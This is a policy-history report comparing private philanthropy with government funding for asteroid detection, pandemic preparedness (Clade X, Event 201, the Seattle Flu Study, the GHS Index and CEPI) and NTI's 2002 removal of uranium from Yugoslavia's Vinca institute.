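Private money did much more for another telescope that will help find asteroids. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile photographs the southern sky every few nights, and software compares the images to find anything that has moved. In January 2008, software developer Charles Simonyi's fund gave $20 million to the project, then called the Large Synoptic Survey Telescope, and Bill Gates gave $10 million.

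The gifts helped pay for the observatory's large mirrors, which take years to cast and polish. The University of Arizona cast the main one, 8.4 metres across, in 2008. The National Science Foundation did not begin paying for construction until 2014, and the Department of Energy paid for the camera. The two agencies contributed more than 600 million dollars, so the two gifts were around a twentieth of the total. The observatory released its first images in June 2025.

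B612 had counted on this telescope as well. The foundation called Sentinel and the Chilean telescope together "the optimal solution" in its *B612 Official Statement to NASA Following Canceled Space Agreement Act*, which is dated 2014 but was issued in 2015.

The Rubin donors took a smaller risk than Sentinel's donors would have. They paid for the mirrors, the slowest part of a project that the government was likely to finish, while Sentinel needed private money for nearly everything. Astronomers had made the observatory their top priority among large ground-based projects in 2010, so the government would probably have built it without the gifts. The gifts probably sped it up, because work on the mirrors began six years before federal construction money arrived. However, if the government had refused to fund the rest, the donors would have paid for mirrors without getting a telescope.

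### B612 today

B612 now works mainly on software and public education, which cost far less than a spacecraft. Phonandroid's *Cette fondation veut protéger la Terre des astéroïdes* describes B612's main tool, ADAM, which calculates asteroids' orbits and their chance of hitting Earth. The open-source platform runs on Google's computers and holds more than 8.6 billion data points from astronomical observations.

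The foundation and the University of Washington developed THOR, a program that finds asteroids in old images. Astronomers usually need to photograph an object several times in one night to see that it is moving. THOR instead tries many possible orbits and checks whether points of light from different nights fit one of them. It can therefore discover asteroids in images taken for other purposes, without new telescope time. Governments paid for many of the telescopes that took these images.

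The foundation also supports Asteroid Day, an annual event on 30 June that the United Nations recognises. David's *Can a nonprofit help protect Earth from dangerous asteroids?* quotes the foundation's president, Danica Remy, as saying that the public needs to learn about both the risks and the opportunities of asteroids. The foundation's giving has been much smaller since Sentinel. Its Schweickart Prize, for people early in their careers with ideas about planetary defence, includes a 10,000-dollar grant and a piece of meteorite, according to PR Newswire's *Five Astronauts Converge in Arizona for Asteroid Day* (2026).

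## Pandemic preparedness paid for by foundations before COVID-19 and what governments adopted

For about twenty years before COVID-19, foundations paid for disease surveillance, policy research and pandemic exercises. Governments acted on few of the resulting proposals before 2020 and on more of them after the pandemic began. Because the pandemic gave governments obvious reasons of their own to act, it is hard to tell how much of this the foundations caused.

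### Disease networks that crossed borders

Around 1999 the Rockefeller Foundation returned to disease control by supporting the Mekong Basin Disease Surveillance network. Cambodia, China, Laos, Myanmar, Thailand and Vietnam agreed in 2001 to share news of outbreaks through it. Health officers on either side of a border could then warn each other without waiting for a report to pass through both capitals. Rockefeller later supported similar networks in eastern and southern Africa. Health ministries employed most of the people who did the work, while donors paid for training, meetings and coordination.

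Sam Nunn's Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) ran a biosecurity programme alongside its nuclear work. In 2003 it helped Israeli, Jordanian and Palestinian health officials form a network, which they used during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. It also gave WHO $500,000 for a revolving fund, so that experts could travel to outbreaks before governments pledged money.

In 2015 WHO's member states created a much larger contingency fund for the same purpose, and governments have supplied most of its money. WHO had just responded late to Ebola in West Africa, so its members would probably have wanted such a fund even if NTI had never paid for one.

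### Buying independence from the government

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, became a major funder of biosecurity policy in 2016. It mainly directs the giving of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its chief grantee in this field was the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a think tank founded in 1998.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
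| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2016 | Johns Hopkins | $2.7 million | Fellowships for future leaders in biosecurity |
| January 2017 | Johns Hopkins | $16 million | General support and work on global catastrophic risks |
| March 2017 | Georgetown University | $3.5 million | General support for its health security centre |
| September 2019 | Johns Hopkins | $20.2 million | Research, advocacy and the fellowships |
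| 2023 | Johns Hopkins | $10 million | Biosecurity research |

Each grant covered three years. The amounts come from Open Philanthropy's pages, including *Georgetown Center for Global Health Science and Security* (2017) and its pages on the fellowships and the 2019 award. *CHS*, a page from the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, lists the 2019 award as 19.5 million.

Open Philanthropy's 16 million dollar grant to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security was almost the reverse of a foundation handing work over to the state, because it would help the Center rely less on government money. According to Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017), the Center relied heavily on US government grants and contracts, which took up its leaders' time and made it harder for them to criticise policy. About 1.5 million dollars a year would let staff turn down projects they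 thought less important. Another 1.3 million would partly replace money from the Center's former host, a Pittsburgh hospital group.

The grant came to about 5.3 million dollars a year, but Open Philanthropy expected the Center's budget to rise by only 2.7 million, from 5.3 to about 8 million, so roughly half the grant would replace other income. Open Philanthropy wanted franker advice from the Center as well as more work, so this was not necessarily a poor result.

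Open Philanthropy thought the Center had strongly influenced policy around the time of the 2001 anthrax attacks, but saw less clear evidence of influence since. Open Philanthropy attributed this to tight funding and dependence on government contracts, both of which a grant could fix, and to the government's declining interest in biosecurity.

### Clade X and Event 201

Part of the new money paid for exercises in which former officials act out a crisis. In Clade X, held in Washington on 15 May 2018, the players formed an imaginary National Security Council. In the scenario, a terrorist group had released an engineered virus, which killed 150 million people within twenty months of the start. The Center made six recommendations based on the exercise. One was to develop the ability to make vaccines for a new disease within months, which CEPI, the vaccine fund, was already working towards. The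 Center also called for stronger public health agencies and better preparation by national security officials.

Days before the exercise, however, the White House began to break up the National Security Council's directorate for global health security, which the Obama administration had created after the Ebola outbreak.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security held the Event 201 pandemic exercise in New York on 18 October 2019, with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation as co-hosts. In the scenario, a fictional coronavirus spread from pigs in Brazil and killed 65 million people in eighteen months. The players came mostly from business, government and public health. The recommendations called for companies and states to work together to build bigger stockpiles, keep trade and travel going, add vaccine factories and counter misinformation. When a real coronavirus appeared two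 months later, conspiracy theorists claimed that the hosts had planned it, and the Center had to explain that the exercise was not a prediction.

Governments had little time to act on Event 201 before COVID-19, but they had twenty months to act on Clade X and made no large change in response. American officials could also learn these lessons without a foundation, because the US health department ran its own exercise, Crimson Contagion, between January and August 2019. It simulated a flu from China that infected 110 million Americans. The exercise exposed confusion about which agency was in charge and where the money would come from, and both problems remained in 2020.

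### How the Seattle Flu Study found the virus

Gates Ventures, Bill Gates's private office, funded the Seattle Flu Study, which began in autumn 2018 and aimed to change how cities detect and control epidemics. The funding was 20 million dollars, according to Built In. Researchers collected swabs from people with respiratory symptoms at clinics and in public places, and developed kits that people could use at home. One of the study's leaders told the University of Washington that they had assumed a pandemic was years away.

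In February 2020 the team had recent swabs from the Seattle area and could test them for the new coronavirus. Federal guidance still restricted official testing mostly to travellers and their contacts. But the study's participants had agreed to flu research and had not agreed to have coronavirus results passed to health officials. The research laboratory also lacked the federal certification needed to give patients their results. And because the government had declared an emergency, new coronavirus tests needed authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

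The infectious disease researcher Helen Chu and her colleagues began testing on 25 February without approval. Within days they found the virus in a teenager who had not travelled, and the state laboratory confirmed the result on 28 February. Regulators then told the team to stop testing. The FDA loosened its rules on 29 February, but only for certified laboratories.

Trevor Bedford, a biologist on the project, compared the teenager's virus with that of a traveller who had fallen ill in January, and inferred that the virus had been spreading undetected for about six weeks. Later genetic work made it more likely that the teenager's virus had arrived separately in February. The public warning was right, but the six-week estimate was probably too long.

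The study detected the virus only slightly before ordinary medical testing did. Doctors at a hospital in nearby Kirkland found cases at almost the same time, after federal officials widened the testing criteria. When the Seattle team later tested its stored swabs, it found no infections from before about 20 February. Without the legal obstacles, the team might have raised the alarm about a week sooner. A week matters when an epidemic doubles every few days, but it is a shorter delay than accounts of a blocked discovery suggest.

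On 23 March 2020 the researchers and local health officials launched the Seattle Coronavirus Assessment Network (SCAN), again with money from Gates Ventures. The Gates Foundation separately committed $5 million to help the region's health agencies detect the virus, according to CLP Magazine. SCAN sent out more than 17,500 free home kits. In May the FDA made SCAN pause testing because home collection needed its own authorisation. It resumed in June.

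The Brotman Baty Institute's *UW Medicine-BBI SCAN Program Sunsetting; Seattle Flu Study becomes Seattle Flu Alliance* announced that both projects would stop recruiting on 31 July 2022. Their scientists continued the research through the new alliance, but no government took over the home-testing network. In September 2020, the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began building a national system to test sewage for the virus. The system needs no volunteers and returns no personal results, so it avoids most of the legal problems the Seattle team faced.

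### Whether the Index predicted COVID-19 deaths

The Global Health Security Index scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and on wider conditions such as the quality of government. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published it in October 2019. The Economist Intelligence Unit did research for it, and Open Philanthropy, the Gates Foundation and the Robertson Foundation funded it. The United States ranked first, but the first edition found that no country was ready. Fortune (2021) reports that the average score in the second edition was 38.9, almost unchanged from the first, and that the United States still led with 75.9.

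*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared countries' preparedness scores with their COVID-19 deaths per million up to 1 July 2020. The correlation was positive, at 0.31, so higher-scoring countries tended to report somewhat more deaths, the opposite of what would be expected if preparedness saved lives. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found a positive correlation of 0.52 early in the pandemic among Britain and the main European Union countries. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020 and was −0.55 by July 2021.

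Early data made prepared countries look worse for two reasons. Countries with good laboratories count more of their deaths, and countries with high preparedness scores tend to have more old people, who were the most likely to die from the virus. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* adjusted for these factors one at a time, at 300 days after each country's first case. A 10 percent higher preparedness score was associated with 3 percent more reported deaths, but with 7 percent fewer deaths after adjusting for undercounting and 10 percent fewer after also adjusting for age. Even the last result was only borderline statistically significant.

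Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, made similar corrections for 183 countries. They estimated how many excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number, each country would have had if its residents had died at the same rates as Americans of their age. They then divided the country's actual excess deaths by that estimate. After adjusting for national income, an index score five points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower.

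The result disappeared when the researchers used excess-death estimates from WHO and The Economist, which rely more on reported COVID-19 deaths. Several of the researchers worked at NTI, and the senior researcher, Jennifer Nuzzo, had helped lead the Index. They therefore had an interest in the result, but they did publish the failed check.

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) examined infection rates and the share of infected people who died in 177 countries, adjusting for age, income, body weight and other factors. Neither outcome was meaningfully associated with the Index or with other measures of preparedness. Trust in government and in other people predicted infections better. If the link were causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust between people might have cut global infections by 40 percent. The Gates Foundation helped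 pay for both the study and the Index.

*The Global Health Security Index and Its Role* (Prasiska, Osei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 studies, 12 of which covered mortality. Seven found more deaths in countries that scored higher on the Index, three found fewer, and three found no clear link. One study is counted twice because its result reversed over time. This simple count probably makes the Index look worse than it is, because it gives early, uncorrected studies the same weight as later ones.

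Two newer studies split the countries into groups. *The Global Health Security Index*, by Boyd, Baker and Wilson, separates 47 islands from 142 other places, using pre-pandemic scores. On the islands, where closing the border was easier, the scores made no difference. Elsewhere, a place with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people could expect about 27 fewer if its score were 10 points higher, even after controlling for income and corruption. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, by Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), divides 59 countries into advanced and emerging economies. Higher scores went with fewer deaths in 2020 and 2021 across all 59, but the link was mostly not statistically significant within each group.

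The scores therefore seem to reflect something real, much of it the fact that rich, well-governed countries coped better. Consistent with this, effective government had a correlation of −0.60 with the death ratio in Ledesma's study. Rehearsing response plans, which a foundation can pay for far more easily than it can make a government effective, had a correlation of −0.12, and emergency operations had one of −0.03. Neither of these two was statistically significant.

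The Index's creators replied to early critics that the scores record what a country has, not how well its leaders will use it. They added that the United States had scored zero for public confidence in government and ranked 175th for access to healthcare. The reply is fair, but it limits what can be claimed for the Index when results are favourable. In 2023 NTI's Jaime Yassif, who had handled the 2017 Hopkins grant at Open Philanthropy, told CIDRAP in *Study finds strong link between pandemic preparedness and fewer COVID deaths* that there was "clear evidence of the immense value" of building preparedness. The same study found that 62 countries had lower death ratios than the top-ranked United States. Nuzzo and Ledesma (2023), in *Why Did the Best Prepared Country in the World Fare So Poorly*, concede that nobody can fully explain this without an audit of the American response.

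Some officials used the GHS Index scores. Malaysia's science ministry included part of them in its own index of recovery from COVID-19. The GHS Index website now has 2026 scores for African countries.

### What governments built after 2020

Four public programmes came close to what the foundations' grantees had recommended.

| Programme | Money sought | Money provided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CDC forecasting centre | Start-up money, then an annual budget | $200 million from the 2021 relief law, then about $50 million a year |
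| White House preparedness office | Staff and a small budget | A permanent legal basis in December 2022 |
| Pandemic Fund | $10 billion a year | About $2 billion in its first two years |
| American pandemic plan of 2021 | $65.3 billion over 7 to 10 years | No dedicated appropriation |

The CDC's forecasting centre has the clearest link to philanthropy. Caitlin Rivers of the Johns Hopkins Center had argued for a national body to forecast epidemics as the weather service forecasts storms. In 2021 the CDC announced the centre and made her one of its first leaders. But the CDC had run flu forecasting contests since 2013, and a federal working group had recommended better epidemic forecasting in 2016.

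The centre depends on annual appropriations and is part of an agency that lost thousands of staff in 2025. Its 2027 budget was still unsettled at the end of November 2026.

Congress created the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which opened in 2023. In 2025 the Trump administration left the office almost without staff, which it could do even though the law creating the office remained in force. Gerald Parker, the White House official responsible for biosecurity, resigned that July.

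The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, helps poorer countries pay for laboratories, surveillance and health workers. The 2019 Index recommended new international finance of this kind, and in June 2021 a panel appointed by the G20 group of large economies proposed 10 billion dollars a year. The fund opened in 2022 and made its first grants, worth 338 million dollars, in July 2023. Governments have provided nearly all its money, and the Gates and Rockefeller foundations and Wellcome have contributed small shares. The United States, its largest early donor, said in 2024 that it planned to give up to 667 million dollars more by 2026, but it has since closed its main aid agency and left WHO.

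The American plan was by far the largest proposal. The White House published it in September 2021, compared it to the Apollo moon programme, and allotted nearly 40 percent of the money to vaccines. That January, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, which Open Philanthropy had helped to fund, had proposed an "Apollo Program for Biodefense" at about 10 billion dollars a year. The White House asked for an initial 15 billion in a broader spending bill, which did not pass the Senate. It then requested 88.2 billion over five years in its 2023 budget, and Congress did not provide that either.

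Guarding Against Pandemics, a lobbying group funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, campaigned for 30 billion dollars in pandemic preparedness funding until his company collapsed in November 2022. The US government did redirect 5 billion dollars of existing COVID-19 money to new vaccines and treatments in 2023. In August 2025 the health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly 500 million dollars, although mRNA had come closer than any other technology to the speed recommended in Clade X.

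### Separating the donors' influence from the pandemic's

A pandemic that killed more than a million Americans would have led to some new government programmes even if foundations had not paid for reports beforehand. Governments had responded to earlier outbreaks in the same way. In December 2014, Congress approved $5.4 billion in emergency money for Ebola, two years before Open Philanthropy's first grant to the Johns Hopkins Center.

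In September 2021 the European Union set up its own authority for health emergencies, and Germany paid for a new WHO centre in Berlin that analyses signs of outbreaks. Neither depended on a Washington think tank, so they offer a rough comparison with the United States. Researchers could make the comparison more exact by listing the preparedness bodies each rich country created after 2020 and checking whether countries with more foundation-funded experts acted sooner or chose different designs.

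Documents would help show whether the American government drew on philanthropic work. The findings in the 1991 Nunn-Lugar bill, for example, closely followed those of a Harvard study. Early drafts of the 2021 plan, or the emails of the officials who wrote it, might show whether they took specific proposals from Clade X or the Biodefense Commission. Interviews would be weaker evidence, because several of the people involved had moved between government and philanthropy. Beth Cameron, for example, led a White House directorate under Obama, then ran NTI's biosecurity programme, and returned to the White House in 2021 to rebuild the directorate, which the previous administration had broken up.

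Philanthropy's influence would be easier to judge from policies that COVID-19 gave governments no particular reason to adopt. The Nuclear Threat Initiative had long urged companies that sell synthetic DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences, as a precaution against engineered diseases. In April 2024 the White House told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that did so. Even here, philanthropy was one influence among several, because an order on AI had prompted the rule and the government had issued voluntary guidance on screening in 2010. A new administration ordered a revision of the rule in May 2025.

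On the present evidence, governments spent money because of the pandemic, while the foundations probably influenced the design and staffing of a few programmes, most clearly the forecasting centre. The foundations' preparation may have saved the centre months, much as the Harvard study did for Nunn and Lugar. That preparation did not persuade Congress to fund the $65 billion plan, even during the worst pandemic in a century.

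## CEPI's funding from Gates, Wellcome and governments, 2014 to 2026

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) pays companies and universities to develop vaccines against diseases that could cause epidemics. The Gates Foundation and the British foundation Wellcome helped found it, and governments have provided 86 percent of its money so far. Governments were already promising more than half of the money when CEPI launched in January 2017, so it was not simply a private programme that states later took over.

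### Why the Ebola vaccine was late

Scientists at a Canadian government laboratory reported in 2005 that their experimental Ebola vaccine protected monkeys. In 2010 Canada licensed it to NewLink Genetics, a small American company, for about 200,000 dollars. Nobody began testing it in volunteers until October 2014, after Ebola had killed thousands of people in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. A trial in Guinea showed in 2015 that the vaccine worked very well, but by then the epidemic, which killed more than 11,000 people, was fading.

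A company has little commercial reason to finish a vaccine like this. Suppose it must spend 300 million dollars on development, and the disease has a 5 percent chance each year of causing an outbreak large enough to need the vaccine. If one occurred, health agencies would buy 2 million doses at 20 dollars each, or 40 million dollars in total. The company could therefore expect an average of 2 million dollars a year, and would take 150 years to recover the development costs even if the doses cost nothing to make.

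The timing of trials makes this worse. Researchers can test a vaccine's safety and the immune response to it (phases 1 and 2) at any time, but they usually need an outbreak to test whether it prevents illness (phase 3). If they start phase 1 only after an outbreak begins, the outbreak may end before they can finish phase 3.

Governments had paid for some early laboratory work, partly because they feared biological weapons, but money was scarcer for the trials that came next. Gouglas and colleagues later estimated in The Lancet Global Health (2018) that getting one vaccine for each of 11 epidemic diseases through early phase 2 trials would cost at least 2.8 to 3.7 billion dollars, allowing for failures.

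### Who paid at the launch

In July 2015 the vaccine specialists Stanley Plotkin, Adel Mahmoud and Jeremy Farrar proposed a global vaccine-development fund with an initial 2 billion dollars in the New England Journal of Medicine. Farrar directed Wellcome, so the idea came partly from a foundation. Officials, companies and donors discussed it at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2016 and spent the rest of the year planning the new body. Its interim head was John-Arne Røttingen, a Norwegian public health official who had led the steering group for the Guinea trial.

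CEPI launched at Davos a year later. Its founders were the governments of Norway and India, the Gates Foundation, Wellcome and the World Economic Forum. Three governments, Gates and Wellcome promised about $460 million.

| Donor | Pledge in January 2017 |
| --- | --- |
| Japan | $125 million over five years |
| Norway | $120 million over five years |
| Gates Foundation | $100 million over five years |
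| Wellcome | $100 million over five years |
| Germany | About $11 million for the first year |

The governments' share is about 56 percent, and it would be higher if Germany's figure covered five years like the others. CEPI was therefore funded jointly by governments and foundations from the start, whereas the international crop centres relied mainly on the Ford and Rockefeller foundations before CGIAR existed.

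The foundations still did more than match the governments' money. Farrar helped make the original proposal, and the two foundations' five-year pledges gave CEPI a predictable $40 million a year. Governments might have set up a similar fund without them, since Norway was involved early and WHO was drawing up its own list of epidemic diseases that needed research, but they would probably have taken longer to agree on one.

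### How CEPI chooses and funds vaccines

CEPI funds outside developers and has no vaccine laboratories of its own. It picks a disease, invites proposals, and usually backs several candidates because most will fail. It pays developers in stages and can stop funding a candidate that does badly. Its original aim was to take vaccines through phase 2 and store some experimental doses, so that a phase 3 trial could start soon after an outbreak began.

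CEPI's first call for proposals covered Lassa fever, Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) and Nipah virus. More than nine years later, vaccines against all three are still in clinical trials, according to *The Trump Administration’s Foreign Aid Review* (2025, updated August 2026), a fact sheet by the American health policy organisation KFF. CEPI also contributed to the first licensed vaccine against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, but American regulators suspended the vaccine's licence in 2025 over serious side effects.

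CEPI's results with COVID-19 came much faster. In January 2020, less than two weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, CEPI announced funding for three vaccine projects. KFF counts seven licensed COVID-19 vaccines that CEPI helped develop. Governments and companies spent far more than CEPI on most of them, so its share of the credit varies a lot.

### The dispute over access and price

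CEPI attaches conditions to its funding so that people can get the vaccines they need even if they are poor. A contract may require the developer to supply an affected region first, share trial data and charge an affordable price. It may also include a "public health licence", which lets CEPI bring in another manufacturer if the developer cannot or will not continue.

CEPI's first access policy, in 2017, set out detailed expectations on price, data and intellectual property. Large vaccine companies objected, and in December 2018 CEPI's board replaced it with a much shorter statement of principles. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières protested in a 2019 open letter that the new policy lacked firm commitments, including on price. Outsiders could not check the individual contracts because CEPI did not publish them in full.

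CEPI staff defended the change in the journal Vaccine in 2020. They argued that a university with an early candidate and a multinational with a nearly finished one need different terms, and that CEPI could still write strong conditions into each contract. If its standard terms drove companies away, there might be no vaccine to share. CEPI has since published summaries of the access terms in its COVID-19 contracts.

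Both sides could find some evidence in the pandemic. CEPI promised AstraZeneca up to $384 million in return for 300 million doses for COVAX, the international scheme for sharing COVID-19 vaccines. But it gave Moderna only about $1 million, while the US government provided nearly $1 billion for development alone. Moderna sold almost all its early doses to rich countries. Whatever the wording of CEPI's policy, its small early grant gave it little power over a company with much larger customers.

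Middle-income countries could also miss out on low prices. In early 2021 South Africa agreed to pay an Indian manufacturer $5.25 a dose for the AstraZeneca vaccine, more than twice the European Union's price. A separate deal backed by the Gates Foundation had capped the manufacturer's price at $3 a dose for 92 poorer countries, but South Africa was not one of them.

MSF's criticism is therefore strongest on price and secrecy. CEPI's reply is more convincing for rare diseases like Nipah, where CEPI may be the largest funder and a company has few other buyers.

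Governments could settle some of this by treaty. In 2025, WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, under which participating manufacturers would reserve a fifth of their production for WHO to distribute in a pandemic and donate at least half of that share. This depends on an unfinished annex on sharing viruses and the products made from them. Gulf News' *World leaders renew commitment to pandemic preparedness* reports that WHO's members expect to consider the annex in May 2027.

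### Why the foundations' share both fell and rose

CEPI's investor overview of 29 April 2026 puts its total funding at $4,328 million, of which $3,741 million came from public donors, mostly national governments and the European Union. The trend in the remaining funding depends on whether money for COVID-19 is included.

| Period | Money counted | Public | Philanthropic and private |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
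| 2017 to 2021 | Core only | 76% | 24% |
| 2017 to 2021 | Core and COVID-19 | 89% | 11% |
| 2022 to 2026 | Core only | 81% | 19% |
| 2022 to 2026 | Core and COVID-19 | 83% | 17% |
| Both periods | Core and COVID-19 | 86% | 14% |

Governments provided nearly all the COVID-19 money, and most of it arrived in 2020 and 2021. CEPI also received comparatively small gifts from the public through a United Nations Foundation appeal. If governments had given all of the COVID-19 money, these percentages imply that COVID-19 money made up about 54 percent of CEPI's funding in the first period and 11 percent in the second.

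This emergency money made the foundations look like minor donors in the first period. When it ended, their share of total funding rose from 11 to 17 percent, even though governments were paying a larger part of the core budget than before. The core figures are therefore better evidence of who pays for preparedness between pandemics. Governments' share of core funding has gradually risen, from about 56 percent of the launch pledges to 81 percent in the latest period.

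### Half the money for the 100 Days Mission

In 2021 CEPI proposed that the world should be able to produce a vaccine against a new pandemic threat within 100 days. The G7 took up the goal that June and extended it to tests and treatments. The first COVID-19 vaccine had taken 326 days from the publication of the virus's sequence to emergency approval in Britain.

CEPI plans to do much of the work in advance. Scientists would study whole families of viruses and make prototype vaccines for some of their members. If a new virus appeared, they could adapt the nearest prototype using a method regulators already knew, such as mRNA. Trial sites and factories would also be ready beforehand.

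CEPI (2026) counts the 100 days from when scientists identify the threat, whereas Agence Europe's *European Commission allocates nearly €74 million over two years* (2026) describes a target of 100 days from the declaration of a pandemic. WHO first called COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March 2020, 60 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, so the second target would have allowed 160 days from publication of the sequence.

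CEPI asked for 3.5 billion dollars to carry out this plan from 2022 to 2026. It raised just over 1.5 billion at its funding round in March 2022 (Ravelo 2022, *CEPI hopeful despite underwhelming replenishment*). According to *Steps Taken, a Leap Required*, the pledges came from 13 countries and two philanthropic donors. Those two donors, Gates and Wellcome, had promised 150 million dollars each, together about a fifth of the total.

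The shortfall came two years into a pandemic, when governments had strong reason to pay. Each foundation had raised its pledge by half since 2017, but their combined 300 million dollars still left most of the plan unfunded, so governments' free-riding on these two donors can explain only a small part of the gap. Governments may have been relying on each other, and the war in Ukraine had begun two weeks earlier.

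An Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo has since tested CEPI's preparations. The cause is Bundibugyo virus, first identified in 2007 and related to the virus behind the West African epidemic. CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026) reports more than 7,200 confirmed cases and over 3,500 deaths by 13 September 2026, with no licensed vaccine. CEPI's chief executive, Richard Hatchett, had been calling attention to the outbreak in May, more than 100 days earlier.

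CEPI is backing five candidate vaccines and says that its earlier spending on research networks and adaptable vaccine methods made this response faster. That may be true, and the 100-day goal is for a vaccine ready for emergency use, which can come before a full licence. But Bundibugyo virus still had no finished vaccine almost twenty years after health officials learned of it. It had caused only two recorded outbreaks before this one, so the market for a vaccine was even smaller than the market for the Canadian vaccine in 2010.

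### Raising money for 2027 to 2031

CEPI estimates its next five-year plan, CEPI 3.0, will cost 3.6 billion dollars. Devex's *CEPI seeks $2.5B to address health threats, including AI-enabled risks* reports that CEPI had already secured 1.1 billion of this from earlier contributions by donors such as Gates and Wellcome and early pledges from Germany. The foundations gave their money for existing vaccine programmes, so CEPI cannot freely spend it on new ones. It is asking governments and other donors for the remaining 2.5 billion, which is a billion less than it requested in 2022 but a billion more than it raised then.

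The main pledges since May 2026 have been modest. The European Union committed 73.7 million euros for 2026 and 2027, and Singapore also made a commitment. According to CEPI, this keeps the EU's yearly funding at its current level. Agence Europe reports that the EU money comes from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, which ends in 2027. CEPI will therefore need a new EU decision for the last four years of its plan.

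On 21 September Norway pledged 106 million dollars, Britain pledged up to 134 million, and Ethiopia agreed to continue its support. CEPI announced a total of 240 million, which equals the Norwegian and British amounts combined and is just under a tenth of the 2.5 billion. Britain's maximum is 100 million pounds, down from the 160 million it pledged in 2022.

The United States first gave to CEPI in 2020 and has contributed 217 million dollars, about 6 percent of all the money CEPI has received, according to KFF. The US gave 100 million dollars in the 2024 fiscal year. The Trump administration has since left CEPI out of its budget requests. Congress has continued to appropriate money for CEPI, but the administration has not paid it out and has given CEPI no regular funding.

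America's formal position is unclear. A government list showed its CEPI contract as terminated, but CEPI says it never received a termination notice. President Trump's January 2026 list of 66 international organisations that the United States would leave also did not include CEPI. The administration resumed support by pledging 50 million dollars to CEPI's appeal for research on Bundibugyo virus, which was already causing an epidemic, but the regular American funding for preventing future epidemics remained unpaid.

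### What government money does and does not secure

CEPI could survive without Gates and Wellcome, the foundations that helped start it, because losing both would remove less than a fifth of its core funding. The League of Nations' epidemic service, by contrast, depended almost completely on Rockefeller. CEPI has also survived the loss of regular American funding, though that loss is serious because another 100 million dollars a year from the United States would cover about 14 percent of the new plan.

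CEPI is an association under Norwegian law, and no treaty or compulsory dues oblige governments to fund it. Each donor decides every few years how much to pledge, much as donors to CGIAR do. Having many donors protects CEPI if one leaves, but less so if several cut their aid budgets at once, as Britain, Germany and the United States have done since 2025.

Governments also do not get votes in proportion to the money they give. CEPI invites each contributor to send one representative to its Investors Council. The council must approve any single investment above 100 million dollars, but investors hold only four of the board's twelve voting seats, and independent members hold the other eight. A government that wants cheaper vaccines or open contracts therefore has to persuade the board or make its next pledge conditional on those terms.

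## Nuclear philanthropy after Nunn-Lugar and MacArthur's exit, 2001 to 2026

After 2001, governments joined private projects that dealt directly with nuclear material and took over some of the work. They did not join or take over the research, training and criticism of official policy that the MacArthur Foundation paid for, and no government replaced MacArthur when it stopped making nuclear grants in 2023.

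The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which Sam Nunn and the media owner Ted Turner founded in January 2001, was behind two of the best-known uranium projects. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Nuclear Threat Initiative* (2011), Turner promised 250 million dollars in AOL stock, which NTI planned to spend in about five years. The stock then collapsed, and NTI had to find other donors to stay open. The investor Warren Buffett became an important one.

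### The uranium at Vinca

The Vinca Institute of Nuclear Sciences, near Belgrade in what was then Yugoslavia, had 48 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in unused reactor fuel. Bleek (2003) calculates in *Project Vinca* that this was barely enough for one simple bomb. American officials spoke of two and a half bombs, which assumed a more advanced design. Unused fuel gives off little radiation, so thieves could have carried it away safely and hidden it easily. Separating the uranium from more than 5,000 small pieces of fuel would have been slow, but it would have required only ordinary equipment and published chemistry.

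Yugoslavia would give up this uranium only if it also got help managing 2.4 tonnes of used fuel and dismantling an old reactor. The US State Department had no legal authority to pay for managing used fuel, so NTI (2002) committed up to $5 million, to be spent through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). On 22 August 2002, a Russian aircraft flew the unused fuel to Russia under heavy guard.

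The State Department also paid for part of the operation. Kerr (2002), in *International Operation Removes Uranium From Serbia*, puts its contribution at about $2 million, while UPI (2002) reports nearly $3 million. Kerr's figure may cover only one departmental fund, which UPI says provided $2 million of the total.

The legal limit on American aid made little security sense. Bleek counts about 13 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in the used fuel, probably enough for one sophisticated bomb, although Kerr describes the fuel as unusable in weapons. The used fuel was harder to steal because much of it lay deep in a storage pool.

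Nunn believed that the operation would not have gone ahead without NTI. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the deputy secretary of state, Richard Armitage, also told NTI that its help had been "critical". The American government could have asked Congress for wider powers or asked other countries to pay. Either would have taken time, and the uranium would have stayed at Vinca in the meantime. NTI's gift was valuable mainly because American law did not restrict it the way it restricted public money.

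NTI said it did not generally take on work that was "inherently the responsibility of government", and one of its staff told Kerr that it was unlikely to join similar operations. There were also far too many sites for a charity to handle. Dawn's *US to remove uranium from 16 countries* (2002) reports that American officials had identified 24 similar sites. In 2003 American and Russian officials removed fuel from Romania and Bulgaria, and in 2004 the US Energy Department combined such work in its Global Threat Reduction Initiative.

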